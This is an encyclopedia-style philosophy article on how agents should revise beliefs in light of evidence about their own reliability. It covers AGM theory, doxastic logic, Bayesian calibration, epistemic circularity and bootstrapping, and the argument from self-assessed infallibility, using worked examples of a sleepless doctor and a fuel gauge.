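# Self-trust and rational belief revision in agents that assess their own reliability

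## Belief, belief revision and reliability

Belief revision is the change an agent makes to its beliefs when it learns something new. The agent can be a person, a computer program that keeps a database, or anything else that takes some things to be true and can change what it takes to be true. Philosophers and computer scientists have treated the rules for such changes as a separate subject since the mid-1980s, but philosophers who work with probabilities had been asking similar questions for decades before that.

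An agent can learn about itself as well as about the world. It may learn, for example, that its memory is getting worse or that it tends to be too optimistic. It then has beliefs about how reliable its own beliefs are, and these have to fit with everything else it believes. Philosophers speak of self-trust when an agent relies on its own faculties, beliefs or later judgements as guides to the truth.

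### The sleepless doctor

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a medical resident who diagnoses a patient and prescribes a treatment. A nurse tells her that she has been awake for 36 hours. She knows that lack of sleep impairs people's thinking, so she lowers her confidence in the diagnosis until she has rechecked it. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, the diagnosis is an embolism, a blockage in a blood vessel.

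The nurse has said nothing about the patient. Christensen shows how unusual this is by comparing two ways a person who expects sunshine tomorrow might become less sure of it. She might read an updated forecast, which gives her new information about the weather, though her earlier reasoning may have been faultless. Or she might learn that her weather predictions have been systematically too optimistic. This is information about her, and it bears on the weather only because it reveals a flaw in how she reasons.

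### Belief sets

The simplest model treats belief as all or nothing. An agent's belief set, K, contains every sentence that the agent accepts as true at a given time. K is closed under logical consequence, which means that it contains everything that follows from its sentences. No human being reasons that well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains that Isaac Levi addressed this difficulty by interpreting a belief set as what a person is committed to accepting given what she believes, whether or not she has worked it out.

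The dominant theory of how belief sets should change bears the initials of its three originators. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave this AGM theory its classic form. It has three operations:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p together with everything that p and K jointly imply. Nothing leaves the belief set.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other sentences that the remainder no longer implies p.
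- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it, so that the result is consistent (provided that p itself is).

To revise its beliefs by p, the agent first contracts them by ¬p (not-p), which removes whatever contradicts p, and then expands by p. In symbols, K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Suppose the doctor believes that the patient has an embolism and that, if he has one, a scan will show a clot. Since K is closed, she also believes that the scan will show a clot. The scan comes back clear. If she simply added this result to K, she would accept a contradiction, which in classical logic implies every sentence. So she must first remove something from K. Alchourrón and colleagues studied a method that finds the largest parts of the belief set that do not imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of them, and keeps what the selected parts have in common. Here there are two such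 parts, one that keeps the diagnosis but not the rule about scans, and one that keeps the rule but not the diagnosis. If the doctor selects only the part with the rule, she ends up believing that there is no embolism. If she ranks the parts equally, she gives up both the diagnosis and the rule.

The theory does not specify which part is best. That depends on how much the agent values each belief, which theorists often represent by ranking beliefs by "entrenchment". The agent gives up the least entrenched beliefs first.

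Revision in the AGM theory obeys six basic postulates, two of which matter especially for an agent that assesses itself.

- Success: p ∈ K \* p. The agent accepts the new information. Example: the radiologist reports a clear scan, and the doctor now believes that the scan is clear.
- Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K \* p = K + p. If the new information does not conflict with the belief set, the agent simply adds it. Example: the doctor had no opinion on whether the patient is allergic to penicillin; she learns that he is, and all her earlier beliefs stay.

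Success is the more controversial of the two, because an agent may find some statements so implausible that nothing could make it believe them. David Makinson, one of the theory's originators, later proposed a variant in which the agent rejects any input that contradicts a protected core of its beliefs. Vacuity reflects the principle that an agent should give up beliefs only when it has to.

### Beliefs about beliefs

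An agent that reasons about its own beliefs needs a language that can refer to them, such as doxastic logic, the logic of belief. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka founded the field in 1962 by extending ordinary logic with an operator B, meaning "the agent believes that". If e stands for "the patient has an embolism", then Be means that the doctor believes the patient has one, and BBe means that she believes that she believes it. For any statement p, Bp is true when p holds in every possible situation that the agent's beliefs leave open.

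The standard logic for an idealized believer is KD45, as Caie, in *Doxastic Logic*, sets it out. The name lists the four axioms (the axiom K has nothing to do with the belief set K):

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | If the agent believes that p implies q, and believes p, it believes q. |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation. |
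| 4 | Bp → BBp | Positive introspection: if the agent believes p, it believes that it does. |
| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Negative introspection: if the agent does not believe p, it believes that it does not. |

Under a further rule, the agent believes every theorem of the logic. KD45 leaves out the principle that whatever the agent believes is true (Bp → p). The doctor can therefore satisfy all four axioms and still be wrong about the embolism, though the logic implies that she takes each of her beliefs to be true.

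The authority of these axioms is open to dispute. Introspection is a strong demand, and Timothy Williamson, among others, has argued that actual people do not meet it. Caie regards KD45 as one useful idealization among several. He also warns against reading such a logic directly as a set of duties. An ideal believer would plausibly believe that it is ideal, but a rational person who falls short of the ideal is not obliged to believe that she is ideal.

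### Credences

Bayesian epistemology gives each proposition a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences can record that the doctor is surer of the patient's name than of the diagnosis, which a belief set does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* names two core norms. First, credences at any one time should obey the laws of probability, so a doctor with credence 0.90 in an embolism should have credence 0.10 in its absence. Second, when she gets new evidence E, she should conditionalize on it, which means that her new credence in q should equal her old credence in q given E.

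Cr_new(q) = Cr_old(q | E) = Cr_old(q and E) / Cr_old(E)

In practice this takes two steps. The agent sets to zero every possibility that the evidence rules out, and then scales up the remaining ones by a common factor until they again add up to 1. Take some invented figures for the doctor and the scan:

| Possibility | Before the scan | After a visible clot | After a clear scan |
|---|---|---|---|
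| Embolism, clot visible | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Embolism, scan clear | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No embolism, clot visible | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No embolism, scan clear | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 |

Her credence in an embolism starts at 0.90 (0.81 + 0.09). A visible clot raises it to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99. A clear scan lowers it to 0.09/0.18, or 0.50. The AGM doctor had to choose between her diagnosis and her rule about scans, but this doctor's earlier credences already determine how much a clear scan counts against an embolism.

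The result depends heavily on those earlier credences. A colleague who trusted the scanner less would start with different credences and end with different ones, even though both doctors would have followed the two norms perfectly. Bayesians disagree about whether any further norm distinguishes good starting credences from bad ones.

### Reliability and calibration

Reliability is how often, or with what probability, an agent's beliefs of a given kind are true. An agent is calibrated if its credences match how often the claims are true, so that eight in ten of the claims it holds with credence 0.8 are true. Suppose the hospital has checked 350 of the doctor's past diagnoses and sorted them by how confident she was and whether she had slept.

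| Her credence | Rested: correct diagnoses | Sleepless: correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 of 50 (0.60) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| 0.8 | 80 of 100 (0.80) | 24 of 40 (0.60) |
| 0.9 | 90 of 100 (0.90) | 28 of 40 (0.70) |
| All | 200 of 250 (0.80) | 62 of 100 (0.62) |

She is perfectly calibrated when rested, but when sleepless she is overconfident at every level, and most overconfident when she feels surest. The table also shows why the definition of reliability needs the words "of a given kind". Her diagnosis of an embolism belongs to three groups with different reliabilities: 0.75 for all her diagnoses, 0.62 for those she made without sleep, and 0.70 for those she made without sleep and with credence 0.9.

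An agent can be reliable without being well calibrated, and vice versa. Someone who gives credence 0.5 to heads on every toss of a fair coin is well calibrated but has no ability to predict the tosses. A doctor who is right 95 times in 100 but never goes above credence 0.8 is reliable but badly calibrated. Coherence guarantees neither property, since the sleepless doctor's credences may still obey the laws of probability. Frequentist statisticians, who judge a method of inference by its objective chance of error, have raised this point against Bayesians.

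Researchers describe calibration more generally with a curve. For each credence x a person might have in q, the curve gives the objective probability y that q is true when she has that credence. She is calibrated where y = x. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, psychologists who measure such curves find that highly confident people tend on average to be overconfident, though this varies by profession, individual and circumstance. Nobody could collect enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of her own curve, so she can only have a more or less well-founded opinion about it.

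### News about the believer

Both models give the doctor clear instructions about the scan. The nurse's remark is another matter.

In the AGM model, the new sentence is "I have been awake for 36 hours". If the doctor had no opinion on this, Vacuity applies, so she adds the sentence and keeps her belief in the embolism at full strength. If she had believed herself rested, she must drop that belief but need not drop the diagnosis. She can even add that three in ten of the confident diagnoses she makes in this state are wrong and still keep this one, since it may be among the other seven. Only a logical conflict forces a belief out of K, and her unreliability does not logically conflict with the patient's embolism. Caie notes a related gap between Hintikka's logic, which covers beliefs about beliefs but not how beliefs change, and the AGM models, which cover change but offer no natural way to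 represent an agent's beliefs about its own revision policy. Later logicians have tried to close this gap by adding an operator for revision to the language.

Credences look more promising, since the doctor can have a credence about anything, including her own condition. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* (Schoenfield, 2025) shows that conditionalization handles faulty instruments well. Suppose the doctor sees a clot on the scan and raises her credence in an embolism from 0.90 to 0.99. A technician then tells her that the scanner has been producing its results at random. A random result is equally likely with or without an embolism, so conditionalizing on both the scan result and the fault returns her credence to 0.90.

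Her own tiredness does not fit this pattern so easily. Before her shift, the doctor might have had credence 0.90 in an embolism, conditional on the symptoms and laboratory results she later found. Her credence conditional on those findings and on her being short of sleep would also have been 0.90, because a doctor's sleep does not affect a patient's blood vessels. So if she now conditionalizes on what the nurse told her, her credence stays the same. She could have started from other conditional credences, but neither core norm required her to. Christensen makes a similar point about a scientist with a drug in his coffee. He does not call it a counterexample to conditionalization, because the scientist also learns what time it is when he hears the news, and it is unsettled how to conditionalize on that sort of information.

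The basic models therefore contain no rule for the kind of evidence the nurse has given the doctor, which philosophers call higher-order evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* lists fatigue and bias among the everyday sources of such evidence. A rule would be hard to write. The doctor's record suggests a credence of 0.70, but she may have read the laboratory results correctly, in which case they support the diagnosis as strongly as ever. The weight of higher-order evidence also varies. Someone who hears from a smirking practical joker that she has swallowed a hallucinogenic drug may reasonably carry on as before. An eyewitness who saw a murderer at close range, and then learns that eyewitnesses under stress tend to be overconfident, is in a harder position, because she would have to discount what she saw herself. The general question is whether and how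 an agent should revise its beliefs in light of its view of its own reliability.

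## Self-trust and what could justify it

If the sleepless doctor rechecks her diagnosis by rereading the laboratory results, she relies on the same eyes, memory and tired brain that she used to make it. She could ask a colleague instead, but she would still have to understand the answer and judge whether the colleague is reliable. Whatever she does, she has to trust herself at some point, and philosophers disagree about what entitles her to do so.

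### What an agent trusts when it trusts itself

The doctor can trust her faculties, such as eyesight, memory and reasoning. She can also trust a belief she holds now, such as the diagnosis, or the judgement she will reach tomorrow after a night's sleep. She can trust some of these and not others. After the nurse's remark, for example, she might stop trusting the diagnosis but still trust her eyes, and expect tomorrow's judgement to be better than tonight's. The debate about justifying self-trust mostly concerns faculties, because an agent that trusted none of them would have no beliefs to assess.

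Trusting a faculty is also different from believing that it is reliable. Fricker (2014), in *Epistemic Trust in Oneself and Others*, starts from reliance in general. A driver who passes the last petrol station relies on having enough fuel, because her plan takes this for granted and will work only if it is true. Similarly, an agent relies on its faculties when it uses them to form beliefs, since this generally leads to the truth only if the faculties are reliable. The agent need not have an opinion on whether they are. A toddler trusts his eyes without having considered the matter. A philosopher convinced by the sceptics may suspend judgement about her eyes and still step out of the way of a bus. Fricker regards the philosopher's position as unfortunate but possible.

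### The circularity problem

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, asks how anyone could show that sense perception is reliable, by which he means that it tends to produce true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter. His argument extends to every faculty:

1. It is not self-evident that a faculty is reliable, so an agent needs reasons to believe it.
2. The agent can get reasons only by using some faculty.
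3. If it uses the faculty it is checking, it already relies on what it wants to show.
4. If it uses a different faculty, it must check that one too.
5. Human beings have only a few kinds of faculty, so the chain of checks soon returns to one they have already used.

So no person can verify that all of their faculties are reliable without relying on some of them. A related but stricter result in mathematical logic limits what a formal system can prove about its own soundness.

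According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, the simplest check is a track record like the one the hospital compiled for the doctor. But somebody had to look at scans and charts to find out which of her diagnoses were correct. In Alston's example, a person believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. To check this, someone else must look outside, or at least at a photograph. Pointing out that people who trust their senses make successful predictions doesn't help either, since they have to look to see whether the predictions came true.

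Alston calls a source of belief "basic" if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He finds it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but admits he has not proved it. An argument from pure reason, of the kind Descartes attempted, might still show that perception is reliable, but the reliability of reason itself would remain to be shown.

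Alston also holds that a circular argument of this sort can justify its conclusion. Suppose someone finds that 97 per cent of a large sample of perceptual beliefs are true and concludes that perception is reliable. Her premises do not include the claim that perception is reliable, so she does not simply assume her conclusion. She does need justified beliefs about goldfinches and the like, but on many theories of perception she has these as soon as things look a certain way to her and she has no reason to think otherwise. She does not first need a justified belief that her eyes are reliable. If she did, Alston argues, by the same reasoning she would need a further justified belief that looking combined with that belief is reliable, and so on without end.

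Alston accepts that his argument for the reliability of perception has two limits. It cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, even in practice, because that person will reject its premises. It also cannot satisfy someone who insists on showing that she is justified in accepting every premise she uses, because she will soon have to cite the reliability of perception, which is what the argument is meant to establish. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that such arguments have further limits, and that Alston's view has more serious drawbacks than he thought.

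### Bootstrapping

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel published an example, which Titelbaum retells in *Tell Me You Love Me*, of an agent who uses a source of information to "prove" that the source is reliable. Roxanne doesn't know whether the fuel gauge in her car works. Each day she reads it, believes that the tank contains what the gauge indicates, and concludes that the gauge was correct that day. After many days she notes that it has been correct every time and infers that it is reliable. This kind of reasoning is known as bootstrapping.

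The table applies her method to two imaginary gauges, one that works and one that shows "full" or "low" at random.

| | Fuel in the tank | Working gauge | Random gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Full | Full | Low |
| Day 2 | Low | Low | Low |
| Day 3 | Low | Low | Full |
| Day 4 | Full | Full | Full |
| Day 5 | Full | Full | Low |
| Correct by Roxanne's method | | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Correct by a dipstick | | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

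Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge works, reading it is a reliable process, so her beliefs about the tank are justified according to the theory. From those beliefs she can infer, by simple logic and ordinary induction, that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory on which a source can justify beliefs before the agent has justification for thinking the source reliable. Alston's defence of track-record arguments depends on the principle that a source can do this. In an abstract published by UC Santa Cruz, Roger White gives a similar example without a gauge, in which someone looks at a series of cards, judges each to be the colour it appears to be, and concludes that her colour vision must be highly reliable.

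According to Titelbaum, bootstrapping goes wrong because it creates a "no-lose investigation". Roxanne starts without justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. If reliabilism is true and she knows it, she can work out in advance that she will gain this justification if the gauge is reliable, and no evidence against its reliability if it is not. Titelbaum compares her to a king who has heard that his jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is correct, and to invent convincing ones if it is not. Hearing the stories should not make the king any surer of the rumour.

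In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) argues that Roxanne makes her mistake on the first day, when she believes the gauge outright while its reliability is an open question. In ordinary cases, her credence in what the gauge indicates should equal the reliability she expects of it. Suppose she thinks the gauge is equally likely to work or to be random, and the tank is equally likely to be full or low. The expected reliability is then 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.75, so when the gauge shows "full", her credence that the tank is full should be 0.75. Her credence that the gauge works should stay at 0.50, because a random gauge was just as likely as a working one to show "full". After five days, her credence that all five readings were correct should be 0.50 + 0.50 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.516. If she had checked the readings with a dipstick and found five matches, her credence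 that the gauge works would have risen to 0.50/0.516, or about 0.97.

This works well for gauges, but it is harder to apply to an agent's own mind. If the agent needed justification for thinking its faculties reliable before it could use them, and could get that justification only by using them, it could never start using them. James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that any theory that rules out bootstrapping will lead to scepticism for this sort of reason. Barnett thinks scepticism can be avoided. For example, trust in one's own faculties might be justified by default, or different rules might apply to faculties inside the agent and to sources outside it.

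An agent could also use a faculty to judge that same faculty's reliability, for instance by reasoning about whether its reasoning is sound. Unlike bootstrapping, this can produce an unfavourable answer, so a favourable one may be some evidence of reliability. Barnett imagines an island where knights always answer correctly and fools answer at random. If a visitor thinks an islander is equally likely to be either, and he claims to be a knight, her credence that he is one should rise from 1/2 to 2/3. But suppose there are also knaves, who always answer incorrectly, and she thinks all three types are equally likely. His claim then raises her credence that he is a knight and her credence that he is a knave from 1/3 to 2/5 each, so the reliability she should expect of him remains 1/2. This is why the method fails against Descartes' worry that a demon had designed his reason to mislead him.

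### Trust without a proof

Richard Foley, whose 2001 book Fricker examines, accepts that nobody can defend her own faculties without begging the question, but denies that anyone needs to. Anyone who wants to have beliefs has to use the faculties she has. Fricker finds in this an implicit argument that nobody has a duty to refrain from using her faculties, because nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do. If a person reflects as carefully as she can, and her picture of the world still implies that she is broadly reliable, her beliefs are rational in Foley's sense. They may also be badly wrong, as they would be if she were a brain in a vat with artificial experiences.

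In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski regards self-trust as natural, and as involving a feeling of confidence as well as reliance. On her view, self-trust is the foundation of what people take rationality to be, so someone who asks for a reason to trust herself is already relying on self-trust.

Keith Lehrer uses the circle to defend self-trust in his 1997 book on the subject. He starts from the premise that I am worthy of my own trust in what I accept. This premise makes it reasonable for me to accept whatever I accept, including the premise itself. Lehrer compares it to the keystone of an arch, which holds the other stones in place while they hold it up. The support that the premise gives itself cannot be worth much, since the islander who claims to be a knight could say the same. Most of the justification has to come from the agent's other beliefs, such as those about where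 it has succeeded and failed.

These answers support a general trust in one's faculties better than they support any particular use of them. The doctor has to rely on her mind, but at the end of a 36-hour shift she can wait or hand the case to someone else. Foley's appeal to reflection has a similar gap. Fricker objects that he worries too little that reflection might cast doubt on a person's methods. Foley discusses studies in which people commit standard fallacies, and concludes that they can and must learn to do better.

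Epistemic conservatism holds that merely having a particular belief gives a person some justification for it. This would explain why someone who learned long ago that E = mc², and has forgotten the evidence, may go on believing it. Conservatism goes further than the AGM theory, which does not treat believing something as a reason for it. In Kevin McCain's version, a person may keep a coherent belief in p unless her reasons for not-p are better, or are equally good and not-p fits her other beliefs at least as well. This answers Richard Feldman's objection about a detective who has equally good evidence against two suspects. If the detective happened to suspect Lefty first, conservatism seemed to let him go on believing that Lefty did it. On McCain's version, he must suspend judgement. But both conditions, as worded, require reasons for not-p. The nurse gave the doctor no reason to think that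 the patient does not have an embolism, so McCain's rule would seem to let the doctor keep the diagnosis.

### From trust in oneself to trust in others

Foley and Zagzebski both argue that an agent is inconsistent if it trusts itself but not others. I trust my own faculties although I cannot prove them reliable. Other people have similar faculties, and I learned much of what I believe from them. If I treat like cases alike, I should give their opinions some initial credit too, even when I know nothing in particular about the people who hold them. Specific evidence that someone is unreliable can cancel this credit.

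Fricker tests two versions of this argument. In one, if I believe that I am reliable and that certain features make me so, I should expect other people with those features to be reliable too. Fricker accepts the inference but doubts that it leads to trust in people generally. Basic human equipment makes people reliable about dull matters, such as whether there is a table in front of them, but reliability on the questions people ask each other depends on training, care and experience. A patient trusts a doctor because the doctor went to a good medical school, regardless of how reliable the patient is. A shared upbringing gives even less support for trusting people generally, because it would favour people from one's own school over a stranger at the bus stop.

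In the other version, I have no view about my reliability and begin only from the fact that I rely on myself. Fricker replies with the case of someone fleeing a predator who has to cross a ravine on a rotten-looking bridge. If he survives, he can consistently refuse to cross similar bridges when nothing is chasing him. Likewise, people have no choice but to rely on their own faculties, but they can decline to rely on a stranger. Fricker suspects the argument is appealing because it seems disrespectful to trust others less than oneself. In her view, respect can be a reason to listen to someone carefully, but never to believe what they say.

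She also considers the objection that trust in others is as basic as trust in oneself, since children learn by believing adults. She points to experiments in which quite young children rejected what an adult told them when it conflicted with what they could see.

Her case against the general argument is strong, especially where people rely on themselves only because they have to. But the inference she accepts can also give people reason to doubt themselves. If the doctor learns that her colleagues misdiagnose more patients when they have not slept, and knows of nothing that makes her an exception, she should expect the same of herself.

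### Fallibility and credence 1

Sven Rosenkranz argues, against Christensen, that a person who admits her fallibility in some area must be ready to stand corrected by future evidence, but need not lower any of her present credences. On his view, she may even be certain of claims in that area, giving them credence 1. When she bases a belief on evidence, she trusts that the evidence comes from a proper source and that she has judged its force correctly. Rosenkranz holds that this trust can be rational without further evidence.

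His claim is most plausible for the bare admission that one can make mistakes, which is true of everyone on almost every subject. The doctor knew that much before the nurse spoke. She now has her record without sleep, and she can learn much more from it than that she is fallible. Credence 1 also fits awkwardly with conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for learning. If she gives credence 1 to an embolism, conditionalizing on any evidence she had given a nonzero probability will leave it at 1. To stand corrected, she would have to revise her credence in some way other than conditionalizing.

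## Taking oneself to be infallible and omniscient

The most favourable view an agent could take of its own reliability is that all its beliefs are true and that it believes every truth. Few people would claim either, but in the standard logic of belief every ideal believer accepts a version of the first claim. An agent that accepts both claims seems to have no reason ever to change its mind.

### Two self-assessments

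In the notation of doxastic logic, the two claims look like this:

- Self-assessed infallibility: B(Bp → p), for every p. The agent believes that if it believes p, then p is true.
- Self-assessed omniscience: B(p → Bp), for every p. The agent believes that if p is true, then it believes p.

The arrow has its usual meaning in logic. "If A, then C" is false when A is true and C is false, and true otherwise.

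Both formulas start with a B, so they describe what the agent believes about itself, which may be badly wrong. Without the first B, they would mean that the agent really is infallible (Bp → p) or omniscient (p → Bp). Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, thinks it would be a mistake to demand infallibility even of an ideally rational agent, since misleading evidence can fool anyone. He thinks demanding omniscience would be even less appropriate.

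Philosophers also use "infallible" in other ways. In *Against the Doctrine of Infallibility*, Willard-Kyle applies it to propositions that a given person cannot believe falsely, such as "I exist". Every mathematical truth is infallible in this sense, even for an infant, but the sleepless doctor's diagnosis is not, however sure she feels.

### What introspection implies

In KD45, every agent takes itself to be infallible. To prove this, let p be any sentence, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". There are two cases.

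1. The agent believes p. The sentence "if I believe p, then p is true" follows from p, and the agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. So it believes this sentence.
2. The agent does not believe p. By negative introspection, it believes that it does not. "If I believe p, then p is true" follows from "I do not believe p", because a conditional is true when its first half is false. So again the agent believes it.

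The proof uses only negative introspection and closure under logical consequence. It doesn't depend on the agent's track record, so the doctor takes herself to be infallible whether she has been awake for 36 hours or has had a good night's sleep. The logician Raymond Smullyan called such agents "conceited". Rieger counts the result against KD45. He thinks a logic should require agents to believe only its theorems, and "if the agent believes p, then p is true" is not a theorem of KD45. KD45 also becomes inconsistent for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences, as Ahrenbach (2024) shows in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*.

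Omniscience is different. Whether a KD45 agent believes "if p is true, then I believe p" depends on its opinion of p.

| The agent's opinion | Does it believe "if p is true, then I believe p"? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It believes p | Yes | By positive introspection, it believes that it believes p. |
| It believes not-p | Yes | It believes that the first half of the conditional is false. |
| It believes neither | No | By negative introspection, it believes that it does not believe p. If it also believed the conditional, it would infer not-p, and so would have an opinion after all. |

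An introspective agent that takes itself to be omniscient must therefore believe either p or not-p for every p. For example, it must believe either that the patient's great-grandmother was left-handed or that she was not.

Omniscience also implies infallibility, provided that the agent is consistent. Suppose an omniscient agent believed p although p was false. Then not-p would be true, so the agent would believe not-p as well and contradict itself. An agent that takes itself to be omniscient and consistent can follow this reasoning and conclude that all its beliefs are true, even if it has no powers of introspection. Infallibility does not imply omniscience, since an agent that believed only the truths of logic would never be wrong but would know nothing about medicine.

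### Moore's paradox

An agent that thought it had missed a particular truth would have to believe a sentence of the form "p, and I don't believe p". If it thought a particular belief of its own was false, it would have to believe "I believe p, and not-p". The philosopher G. E. Moore observed that such sentences are absurd to assert even though they can be true. His example was "I went to the pictures last Tuesday but I don't believe that I did", which would be true if the speaker had gone but forgotten it.

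In *Moore's Paradoxes and Iterated Belief*, Williams (2007) explains why "p, and I don't believe p" and "I believe p, and not-p" are also absurd to believe. If the first is true of someone, it shows only that she is not omniscient, and the second shows only that she is fallible, neither of which is a failure of rationality. But a person who believes the first thereby believes p, which makes its second half false. A person who believes the second believes not-p, so her belief can be true only if she also believes p and therefore has contradictory beliefs. She could discover either problem with a little reflection.

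These explanations assume some self-knowledge. Yamada (2026) shows in *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* that an agent without positive introspection can consistently believe "p, and I don't believe p", although the belief would be false. With positive introspection, the agent would also believe that it believes p, which contradicts its belief that it doesn't. In KD45, every sentence that an agent cannot believe is equivalent to a sentence of Moore's first kind. If φ is such a sentence, the agent never believes φ, so φ is true in exactly the same cases as "φ, and the agent does not believe φ".

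An agent can avoid these absurdities without taking itself to be infallible. Rieger compares ten logics of belief and finds that the weakest one that avoids the absurdities, which he calls K5c, needs only one principle about self-knowledge: if the agent believes that it does not believe p, then it does not believe p. This principle rules out believing any sentence that could be true but could not be true if believed, and it does not make the agent conceited. K5c may still be too weak, as Rieger accepts, because it permits the belief "it's raining, but I don't believe that I believe it's raining".

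### An argument for keeping one's beliefs

Now suppose that an agent takes itself to be both infallible and omniscient. It can reason as follows:

1. All my beliefs are true, so any belief I gave up would be a true one. I have no reason to give anything up.
2. I believe every truth, so anything I don't already believe is false. I have no reason to add anything.
3. I should change my beliefs only if I expect the change to be an improvement.
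4. So I have no reason to change my beliefs.

This also covers revision, which both adds and removes beliefs.

The philosopher Isaac Levi supports the third premise. In *How infallible but corrigible full belief is possible* (2016), he holds that people should change their beliefs only for good reason, and that what counts as a good reason depends on the goals of their inquiry. William James named two goals, finding truth and avoiding error. Levi replaces the first with finding information. On either version, an agent that gives up a belief it takes to be true expects to lose truth or information without avoiding any error.

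Willard-Kyle argues that a person should not always adopt beliefs that she knows would be true if she adopted them, because some would undermine the standing of her other beliefs. If so, an agent cannot judge whether a change is an improvement just by counting the truths it would gain and lose. This does not help an agent that takes itself to be omniscient, which expects to gain no truths in any case, but it could matter to other agents.

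### Two doctors and four possibilities

A small example shows how much each assessment contributes. The two basic questions are whether a patient has an embolism and whether he is allergic to penicillin, so there are four possibilities. Dr Adams believes that the patient has an embolism, but has no opinion on the allergy. Dr Brown believes that the patient has an embolism and is not allergic. Both doctors are consistent and introspective.

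Each set of the four possibilities corresponds to a proposition, so there are 16 propositions, or eight pairs of a proposition and its negation. Each pair corresponds to a yes-or-no question, including the trivial one of whether any of the four possibilities is the case. Adams has an answer to four of these questions and Brown to all eight.

Adams takes herself to be infallible, because everything she believes is true in both of the possibilities she considers open. She does not take herself to be omniscient. She believes that either the patient is allergic and she doesn't believe he is, or he is not allergic and she doesn't believe he isn't. Moore's paradox implies that she cannot believe either half of this sentence, but she can believe the whole, so she knows that she is missing a truth without knowing which.

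The table lists some changes each doctor might make and how many of the eight answers would be right after each change, according to the doctor's judgment before making it. The allergy test is assumed to be accurate.

| Change | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams changes nothing | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Adams gives up the embolism and has no opinion on anything | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Adams guesses that he is allergic | 8 or 4 | 0 or 4 | 0 |
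| Adams tests for the allergy | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown changes nothing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Brown gives up the embolism but not the view on the allergy | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Brown comes to believe that there is no embolism | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Brown tests for the allergy | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Adams expects to lose by giving up her diagnosis, but she has good reason to test for the allergy. Brown expects no gain from any change and thinks the test would only confirm what he already believes. Taking oneself to be infallible is therefore a reason to keep one's beliefs, but it does not rule out wanting to add to them. Taking oneself to be omniscient as well is much more demanding. This example has 15 consistent sets of beliefs, one for each way of leaving one or more of the four possibilities open. An introspective agent with any of these sets takes itself to be infallible, but it takes itself to be omniscient only if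 its set is one of the four that leave a single possibility open.

### What the assessments cover

The proof from KD45 concerns only the agent's current beliefs, although the first premise of the argument sounds like a claim about its reliability. The proof implies nothing about the beliefs the agent will form tomorrow or how often its method has worked in the past. It would apply equally to an introspective agent that chose a consistent set of beliefs by rolling dice. The result also cannot help to justify a particular belief. If Brown believes in the embolism, he believes "if I believe in the embolism, then there is one" because it follows from his diagnosis, so it cannot give the diagnosis any further support.

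Suppose Brown is convinced that the method by which he arrives at his beliefs never leads to error. Then he has a reason to follow it even when that means changing his mind. If the same method produced all his present beliefs, he will not expect it to overturn any of them, but he would have no grounds for ignoring it if it did. Levi goes further and holds that someone can be certain of all her present beliefs and still regard them as open to correction for good reason.

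Agents do not always know what they believe, and this affects the first two premises. Williams thinks that many and perhaps most of a person's beliefs are unconscious. He adapts an example from Richard Foley. Someone asleep a little under ten miles from Nelson's Column believes that she is within ten miles of it, within eleven, and so on without end. Suppose that Adams has no view on whether a colleague is careless but is not sure that she has none. She may suspect that she thinks him careless and that this is unfair. She then considers it possible that she has a false belief, which negative introspection would have ruled out.

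An agent without negative introspection can also take itself to be omniscient and still lack an opinion. For example, a student in an exam may be sure that she knows the date of a battle although she cannot remember it and does not yet believe any particular answer. She has a reason to search her memory, so the argument works only for agents that know which beliefs they have and which they lack.

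Contrary evidence causes a different problem. Suppose that Brown also has an opinion on what the scan will show, as he must if he takes himself to be omniscient about everything. He expects a clot, and the scan comes back clear. Because his beliefs have no gaps, any observation must either agree with them or contradict them. The AGM theory's postulate of Success requires him to accept the result, but by his present beliefs he would be accepting an error. He could decide that the scanner is faulty, but by similar reasoning anyone could dismiss all evidence against anything they believed. Philosophers call this problem the dogmatism paradox.

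The argument concerns changes of belief that an agent chooses to make. If Brown looks at the scan and finds himself believing that it is clear, he has changed his mind without deciding to. His beliefs now contradict each other, and he can no longer assume that they are all true when deciding which to give up.

### Credences of 1 and 0

If believing something means giving it credence 1, infallibility again follows. *The Relationship between Knowledge, Belief and Certainty* (2013) proves that such beliefs obey exactly the rules of KD45 when the agent has one fixed probability function, and that the probability that the agent has a false belief is 0. An agent that also takes itself to be omniscient gives every proposition credence 1 or 0.

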